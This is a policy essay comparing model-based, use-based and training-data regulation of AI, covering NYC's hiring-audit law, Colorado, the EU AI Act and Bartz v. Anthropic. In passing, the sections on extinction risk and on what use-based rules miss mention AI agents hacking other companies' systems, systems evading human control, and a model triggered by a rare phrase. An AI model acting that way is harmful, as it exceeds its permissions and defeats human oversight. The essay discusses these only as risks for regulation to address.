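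In the largest recent case by money, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay at least $12 billion, and up to $17.1 billion, to settle accusations that it deliberately designed addictive products it knew to be harmful to children. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that prosecutors from 47 states, Washington, D.C., and US territories took part. The case was about social media rather than chatbots, but AI Now's Amba Kak sees a lesson in it for AI, which is that fines and lawsuits come only after the damage. A compute threshold would have been irrelevant, because the alleged harm came from product design. A rule on the application, such as a ban on certain features for children, would have protected them most directly. Kak wants rules that cover the business model as well.

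Electricity costs are harder to address through any of the usual targets. Myers West told the Senate that wholesale prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. Household bills will have risen by less, because that is the extreme figure and the wholesale cost is only part of the retail price. Still, people who have never used AI may be paying for it. No rule about training data or hiring software would change this. The solutions are to control where companies may build data centres and to make them pay for the power stations and grid connections they need. In October 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres, according to a headline in the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

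Myers West also cited 55,000 layoffs in 2025 that companies attributed to AI, about 5% of that year's job losses. She noted that companies have a reason to blame AI, because doing so makes cutbacks look like investment. The figure reflects the reasons companies gave, so the number of jobs AI eliminated could be higher or lower. Employers are the obvious target for regulation here. A law could require notice, severance pay or bargaining before an employer replaces staff with software, regardless of which model the employer bought.

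### Should larger future harms come first?

Existential-risk advocates can accept all of these cases and still say that they are the wrong priority. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in Goudarzi, 2023). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance equals 800 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance equals eight million.

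Near-term-harm advocates mostly reply by rejecting the estimates. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, distinguished real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the established methods engineers use to assess risk. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, not a measurement, but the lack of a sound estimate is no reason to think the risk is small.

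Others accept that AI is dangerous but disagree about who the danger comes from. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. AI Now also applies its second claim to stories of rogue AI. Its researcher Boyan Milanov said in October 2026 that AI companies were responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. On that view, an AI agent breaking into another company's systems is another present harm for which a company is responsible.

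The left-wing press, where many people read the present-harm argument, is divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Ten days later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that there was no need to wait for a catastrophe, because the damage was already visible in fields such as health care and war.

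Estimates of expected deaths are a good reason to spend a lot on preventing extinction. They are a reason to leave hiring software unregulated only if regulating it would use up time, money or votes needed for laws to prevent extinction. Gebru and colleagues believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this political claim needs its own evidence.

### Does existing law already cover present harms?

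Discrimination, fraud and wage theft are illegal whether or not a company uses software to commit them. Opponents of new AI laws say governments should enforce the laws they have, and this argument has some merit. Wang and Barocas note that regulators were applying existing rules to predictive software in employment, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. The Meta settlement shows that prosecutors can obtain billions without an AI-specific law.

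One reply is that enforcement is getting weaker. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told House Democrats in August that opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had persistently tried to cut off its money, dismiss its employees and stop it from supervising companies. They had also sought to withdraw its guidance on AI in credit decisions and on the notices lenders send to rejected applicants. In April, banking regulators had left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised guidance on managing model risk. These complaints are serious, but alone they are a poor argument for a new statute, because it would also go unenforced if the same agency had to enforce it.

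People can't use their rights under existing laws when they don't know what happened to them. Brennan and colleagues write that AI tools are often invisible to the people they are used to judge, and hard to understand even when visible. A rejected tenant who never learns that software scored the application has no reason to sue. Sharma adds that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. Duties to notify people and keep records would therefore make existing laws more useful without creating new offences.

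Some of the practices these advocates object to are also not clearly illegal. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI now depends on, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. Instead, they argue, it has relied on laws written for other purposes, which fit worse with each new technology. They concede that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" but call them wholly incomplete. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together.

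A new federal agency could end up like the consumer bureau, which is one reason to keep the states involved. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The consumer group Public Citizen called the proposal disastrous in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). It was defending the states' power to regulate model development, the target that existential-risk advocates care about most.

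## The case for regulating applications

Use-based regulation sets duties according to what someone uses an AI system for. A hospital that relied on a model to choose treatments would have duties that a novelist using the same model would not, and nobody would need permission to train the model. Advocates focused on near-term harms want some rules of this kind. Many companies that oppose most new AI law also say they prefer use-based rules, though they often have much lighter ones in mind.

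### Why the use might matter more than the model

The first argument for regulating applications is that whether an AI output is harmful can depend on its context. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the same text can be an advertisement or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what they attach.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can (quoted in Willison, 2024). In his view, if the law made creators liable for such harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard would regulate the use of AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where the potential for harm is greatest.

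Howard is right that nobody can give such a guarantee, but a law doesn't have to demand one. Browser makers can't stop fraud, but they fix security holes and warn people about known phishing sites. A law could reasonably expect similar precautions from model developers. Howard's objection is strongest against making developers liable for every harm, whatever precautions they took. Courts are already reluctant to go that far. Wang and Barocas point out that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone, because the law generally limits liability to harm a company could have foreseen. They still think AI developers should bear some responsibility, because developers retain control over the systems they release.

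Supporters also trust regulators who know a particular field. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case*, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the technology company IBM have suggested that airline regulators handle AI in aviation, medical regulators handle AI in medicine, and so on. Existing sector laws can apply well to new technology. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in health care but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

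HIPAA also shows a limit of regulating applications sector by sector. It covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it protects what a doctor dictates about a patient into a hospital's AI note-taker, but generally not what that patient types into a consumer chatbot at home. Sector rules will leave gaps like this wherever people use a general tool outside the institutions that a regulator supervises.

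The last argument for regulating applications is that rules on development could hurt competition. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with such rules, while startups can't. He compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes people who hurt others with one but has no special regime for how manufacturers make it. He also notes that early internet laws applied to browsers and websites, not the underlying protocols.

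The historical argument is selective, because governments regulate how companies make cars, drugs and aircraft as well as how people use them. The argument about startups depends on which developers a law covers. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so most startups will never face them. Far more startups build products on other companies' models than train frontier models, and use-based rules apply to those products. Concern for small firms is a good reason to exempt them or keep their duties light, whatever the law targets.

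### Five tiers of use

An opinion article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, proposes a more detailed scheme that would sort uses into five tiers, with more duties for riskier uses. It argues that because anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, rules on models burden careful companies with paperwork while reckless ones go elsewhere.

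The lowest tier covers open-ended chat and creative writing, where companies would mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Drafting and summarising documents would require little more than disclosure and careful handling of data. For hiring, benefits and loan screening, the deployer would need a documented risk assessment and meaningful human oversight. Clinical decisions and critical infrastructure would require testing for the specific use, continuous monitoring and incident reports. The top tier covers hazardous functions, such as faking someone's voiceprint to get past a security check, and only licensed facilities and verified operators could use them.

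The middle tiers are sensible and resemble laws that several governments have already tried. The top tier is less consistent with the title, because it regulates models' capabilities. To keep a hazardous function inside licensed facilities, someone must find out which general-purpose models can perform it and then stop their developers from offering it to everyone else. If weights are so easy to copy that model rules can't work, this tier won't work either.

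### Who wants use-based rules, and why

Some supporters want strong new duties for deployers. In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups urged Colorado to strengthen its draft rules on automated decisions. Others mainly want fewer rules on development. Perault would mainly rely on existing laws and give prosecutors technical training and more resources where they need them. He would accept new laws if they addressed risks supported by evidence and their benefits exceeded their costs. Better funding for prosecutors would be an improvement, but it would not give a rejected job applicant an audit or an explanation.

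Several of these supporters have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups, and NVIDIA sells the chips that developers use for training. Any model developer also benefits if the law makes its customers responsible for what the model does, as AI Now warned when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Deployers have the opposite interest. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they do make a company's response to an actual bill on uses more informative than its general support for use-based regulation.

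### What a list of uses leaves out

General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to list. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian legislators that people might use the same chatbot in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow, so regulating it one use at a time was a "losing game of whac-a-mole". The witness was talking about the more extreme risks, where the argument is most convincing. The Center for AI Policy similarly argues that sector regulators would miss both misuse that spans many fields and systems that evade human control, and it wants a central regulator to deal with them.

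However, a law can regulate a decision, such as dismissing a worker, whatever software the employer uses, so legislators don't always need to predict which tools will be developed. This works well when the harm comes from a decision that an identifiable organisation makes about a person. It does little about cyberattacks, whether by criminals or by a developer's own AI agents.

A second problem is that deployers can't see flaws that arose in training. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes a good case for continuously evaluating AI in real-world use, because a test before release can't cover every setting in which a system will operate, or tools that don't exist yet. But a hospital that monitors its own system will learn only about the situations that system encounters. If a model behaves badly in response to a rare phrase, the hospital could monitor it for years without finding out.

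Use-based rules also affect far more organisations. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, argues that regulating only by use or risk may sound friendlier to business but "often results in a far broader regulatory scope". Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that this argument deserves more attention. Partly for this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would regulate large developers as companies.

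### Texas House Bill 1709

A Texas bill illustrates Hammond's point. House Bill 1709, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024, would have covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". It defined this as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, anything on a long list that included jobs, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and transportation. Deployers would have had to write impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

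The words "cost" and "terms" made the definition very broad. A ride-hailing company whose software sets each fare is deciding the cost of transportation. A large law firm that lets a chatbot choose which enquiries a lawyer will answer is deciding who gets access to a legal service. Courts would have had to decide whether a fare two dollars higher has a "similarly significant" effect, and until they did, a cautious company would probably have written the assessment. The bill exempted small businesses but could still have covered many thousands of larger companies.

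Legislators could narrow the definition by deleting "cost" and "terms", naming the decisions they care about most, and counting only cases in which the software largely determines the outcome.

Texas narrowed its law differently, by replacing HB 1709 with House Bill 149. The new law took effect in January 2026 and mainly forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination. This removed nearly all the burden on ordinary businesses, but also most of the protection against biased hiring software, because employers rarely intend the bias. Careful drafting can fix an overbroad definition, but each exclusion lets some organisations avoid the rules, and New York City's experience shows how many may do so.

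### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law does not forbid employers from using a tool that is found to be biased.

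The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A gap of two percentage points, like the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, would usually pass easily. For example, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a ratio of 0.96.

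Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The share with audit reports was similar among the 267 employers that had vacancies in New York at the time, 14 of which had posted one.

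These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

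An employer with a bad audit also has a financial reason to keep it private. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would be evidence for it. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Selective publication is a more likely explanation than fair tools, because the auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule.

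Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most results looked consistent with the four-fifths rule. But many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the researchers show that some tools could have violated the rule if those applicants had fared badly.

The required calculations can also miss bias. If a tool scores candidates, the audit compares what share of each group scores above the median. A tool that places men and women above the median equally often could get a perfect result even if it puts almost no women in the top 5% and the employer interviews only those candidates.

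Audits that pool data can also miss problems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to let auditors merge results from different jobs and even different employers. The invented figures below show how misleading merged results can be.

| Jobs | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 for women |
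| Reception | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 for men |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | None: both are 1.0 |

The tool seriously disadvantages one sex in each job, yet the merged audit finds no difference at all.

Enforcement has been poor too. New York State's Comptroller examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office, although its procedures provided for that.

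The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over the agency in 2026, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. This should help with complaints and sloppy audits, but it won't fix the definition of which tools are covered. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting the audits in one public place.

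The law may have had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. No one knows whether the people who read the applications instead are any fairer, because the law doesn't require an audit of them.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much more ambitious than New York's law. It covered "high-risk" systems in many areas of life and required the companies that developed or deployed them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as "never implemented", so there is no evidence about whether it would have worked.

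SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, will require employers to explain rejections and offer human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and dispute what credit bureaus and tenant-screening companies have on file about them.

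That approach works well for factual mistakes, because a tenant who learns that the software confused her with someone who had been evicted can correct the record. The approach does little about bias. Discrimination laws still apply, but she would need evidence about many other applicants to use them.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a pending legal challenge from Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. The state attorney general, who is writing the detailed rules, published an interim draft in October and has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

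In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, that the statement doesn't bind anyone or define an egregious violation. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, an estimate of the compliance costs, a chance for companies to correct violations, and a narrower test for when software influences a decision.

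Some of these requests are fair. Companies will get the final rules only shortly before they must comply, and an informal promise is a weak basis for planning. But they have known since 2024 that Colorado intended to regulate such decisions, and businesses have now asked the state to soften two versions of the law. A use-based law can meet much the same resistance as a model-based one, because it puts costs on employers, lenders and landlords, who are more numerous than frontier developers and have lobbyists in every state.

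California's privacy regulator also has rules on automated decisions that take effect on January 1. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the two states have "vastly different thresholds", and California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law already covers. A national employer may therefore have to give an applicant in Denver rights that an applicant in Los Angeles lacks, or the reverse, even when the same software makes the same decision about both.

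### The EU's high-risk rules and its nudification ban

The EU's AI Act regulates the widest range of uses. It lists high-risk areas, including recruitment, education, credit, policing and migration. A company that supplies a system for use in one of these areas must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Whoever deploys the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and watch for problems.

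The Act relies mainly on a system's intended purpose, so it avoids some of the problems New York had. Companies can claim an exemption if a system does only a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A tool that evaluates job candidates from their personal data would be high-risk even if the employer insisted that a human made every decision. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties.

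No one knows whether these rules work, because they haven't taken effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards for complying with the rules were not ready.

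The Act's duties for general-purpose models were added to the draft later, but they began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules will. One reason is that requiring a few dozen developers to document their models is easier than working out what adequate accuracy means in a school, a bank and a border post.

The same amendment added a ban that took effect within months. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators could move quickly because such an app has one purpose and almost nobody defends it. They didn't need to set an acceptable error rate or decide how much human oversight was enough.

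The ban is too new to judge. It should make it harder for companies to advertise these apps and sell them through app stores. It will do less to stop someone who runs an open-weight image model privately at home. Wang and Barocas, who generally oppose rules about the technology itself, consider this a possible exception. They suggest requiring image generators to have filters that block sexual images of real people, since the harm is immediate and easy to inflict on a large scale. They acknowledge that people have so far found ways around such filters.

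### Audits made for a different kind of AI

Most of these laws rely on audits or assessments that policymakers developed for predictive AI. A predictive system does one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. Wang and Barocas explain that its developer can hold back some past cases and compare the system's predictions with the known outcomes. An evaluator knows what the system is for, can limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. Predictive systems also raise similar concerns in hiring, lending and housing, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them all.

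Most of these assumptions don't hold for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A developer trains a language model to predict text in general, so there is no single task to test and often no correct answer to compare its output with. Evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with standard questions that may have little to do with the work people give the model. Different instructions or a little fine-tuning can also change how well the model does that work.

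Suppose a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a chatbot, asks who stands out, and gets back a few paragraphs with no scores. If the recruiter rewords the question, the chatbot may pick different people, and unless someone saved the conversation, an auditor would have nothing to examine. Local Law 144 applies to a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or ranking, so the paragraphs may not count. If the recruiter asks for a top five, the answer looks more like a ranking, but the law still applies only if the recruiter gives the answer enough weight.

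Wang and Barocas conclude that testing a model by itself can't show what harm it will do, and they criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 for relying on such tests. Their reasoning is persuasive for discrimination, which depends heavily on how an employer sets up a hiring tool, but less so for hacking ability. It also implies that use-based regulation is more expensive than its supporters usually admit. If each employer's instructions can change the result, employers can learn little about their own hiring from a vendor's audit, so each needs its own.

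Responsibility is also harder to trace. In US product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. Investigators can remove a faulty brake from a car and examine it, but once a company has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original developer's work from the later changes. Wang and Barocas expect costly lawsuits about who caused what.

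They still prefer rules based on uses and consequences, partly because companies can design around technical definitions. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly avoid rules based on a compute threshold by training a highly capable model just below it.

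Wang and Barocas would allow rules on the technology itself only under three conditions. Rules on uses must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. They accept that catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, may meet these conditions, because a rule that takes effect only after the misuse would be too late.

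Even when a model could help someone make a weapon, supporters of regulating applications would first look for obstacles outside the model. Someone with a design for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for dangerous biological material and license the people who handle it. These controls depend on attackers having to use suppliers that the authorities can watch. If someone could use AI to find a way to make a weapon from ordinary materials, the controls would be much less effective, and the case for regulating the model would be much stronger.

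## Training data rules that protect people and creators

Rules on applications come too late for someone whose novel, photograph or medical record has already gone into a model. Laws about training data can protect these people earlier, and they have three different aims. Some protect the rights of writers, artists and other creators. Some protect the privacy of people whom the data describes. Others try to make the finished model less biased or more accurate. (Developers can also leave out material that would teach a model dangerous skills, but that protects the public rather than the people in the data.)

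A law can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. A company could license every photograph it uses and still build a face recognition tool that works badly on Black faces. A court record can be free of copyright and still contain someone's home address.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of systems such as hiring tools | Relevant and representative data, examined for bias | Starts in December 2027 for the listed uses |
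| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Documentation of datasets, posted online | In force since January 2026; xAI sued to block it |
| EU data-protection law | Organisations that train on personal data | A legal basis, notice, and rights to object, correct and erase | Regulators have won changes but mostly let training continue |
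| US deletion orders | Companies the Federal Trade Commission accuses of misusing data | Deletion of the data and of models built on it | Used against specialised models |

### Should creators control training?

A rule about outputs can stop a chatbot from reciting a novel, but it doesn't protect a novelist whose book was used to train the model to write well if the model never repeats the book. The novelist can refuse or ask for payment before training, but has little bargaining power afterwards. AI companies also have reason to pay for books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, records that Anthropic prized well-edited books because its customers wanted good writing. The company could have hired writers to produce examples instead, but that would have cost more.

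The main objection is that copyright covers an author's expression, not what readers learn from it. Judge William Alsup, who wrote the order, reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book but don't pay again each time they remember it. The authors feared that AI would flood the market with competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write.

That comparison ignores scale, since schoolchildren can't produce novels nearly as fast as a model can. Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, made a similar criticism two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that a flood of competing works could make training unlawful in many cases, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence of one. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* likewise argues that Alsup "glossed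 over" the effect on the market.

Licensing is also difficult in practice, and Anthropic argued that arranging licences would cost more than the books were worth to it. Alsup assumed for the sake of the ruling that a licensing market could develop, but held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to one. Legislators would have to decide whether it should, and could also choose a levy on developers that would pay authors without millions of separate contracts.

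### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, including the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In 2021 and 2022 the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, mostly Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a permanent library, from which its engineers chose books for training.

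US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test separately to each thing Anthropic had done:

- Training was fair use. Its purpose was to generate new text, which is very different from the purpose of a book.
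- Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and the company did not share the files.
- Building a library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them.

Alsup also doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy only for training and then deleted it. He didn't need to decide that question because Anthropic had kept all its copies.

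The ruling on training depended partly on the models' outputs. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised many books almost word for word. But the public could use the models only through Claude, which used software to filter its replies, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on such a filter, because anyone can run the model without one, so the ruling may protect open-weight developers less.

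Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. Damages for wilful infringement range from $750 to $150,000 per work, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains. The case eventually covered about 482,000 books, so damages could have totalled between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees and other costs. It denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not bind other courts, as the Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* notes.

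Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, after authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments, covering about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

*Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors, says Anthropic certified that it used nothing from the two pirate libraries in any commercial model. Anthropic had trained some models on parts of those libraries, but apparently not ones it sold. News reports that describe the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books, as they often do, are therefore probably wrong. The settlement covers only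 past acts, gives no licence for future training, and leaves authors free to sue over a model's outputs. Anthropic doesn't have to destroy any model, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says it must destroy the pirated files and any copies within 30 days of final judgment.

### Regulating acquisition instead of training

*Bartz* shows the appeal of a rule about how a company gets its data. A court can check downloads and receipts without working out what a model learned from a given book. The rule also leaves developers a lawful way to get data, which Anthropic was already using when the authors sued.

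But such a rule does little for authors' incomes. If Anthropic had bought all 482,000 books second-hand for $10 each, it would have spent less than $5 million, and the authors would have received nothing from those sales. The $3,000 payments penalise past piracy, so a company that buys its books does not have to make them.

Many authors received nothing, even for the piracy. The settlement covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration. Those conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to fewer than half a million works. Acquisition rules are weaker still for most of the web, where pages have no purchase price and a company can read them without bypassing access controls.

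Lawful acquisition also doesn't settle whether the training is lawful, as the legal search company Ross Intelligence found. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos with questions based on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

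Ross's users saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges still looked at what the training was for. Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. The judges also said that "ease is not a justification for copying" and that Ross could have written its questions from about ten million freely available opinions.

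So copyright can depend on the application, even though it looks like a rule about data. That is awkward for general-purpose models, because developers train them before anyone knows everything they will compete with. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in the pending generative AI cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the two June 2025 rulings were also limited to their own facts, and that the US Copyright Office had concluded a month earlier that some training may be fair use and some may not.

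### What disclosure rules reveal

Anthropic's use of the pirate libraries became public only because of the lawsuit, according to Lieff Cabraser. Disclosure laws could let creators find out about such use without suing.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to have a policy for respecting those reservations, wherever they train. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

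Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The list would probably include a national newspaper's website but not a poet's small one. Developers don't have to list individual works.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on copyright, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

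California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems of any size released since 2022, including those that a company has substantially modified by fine-tuning. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted material or purchased data.

The list is long, but a developer can answer much of it in general terms. It could say it used public web pages, licensed material and customer data, some of it under copyright, and a novelist would still have almost no idea whether their books were included. The statute also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement will probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

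xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it while the case went on. The trade-secret argument is reasonable for the exact mixture of data, which companies spend a lot of money refining, as Anthropic did with its books. It is much less convincing for the names of the sources, especially if one of them is a pirate library.

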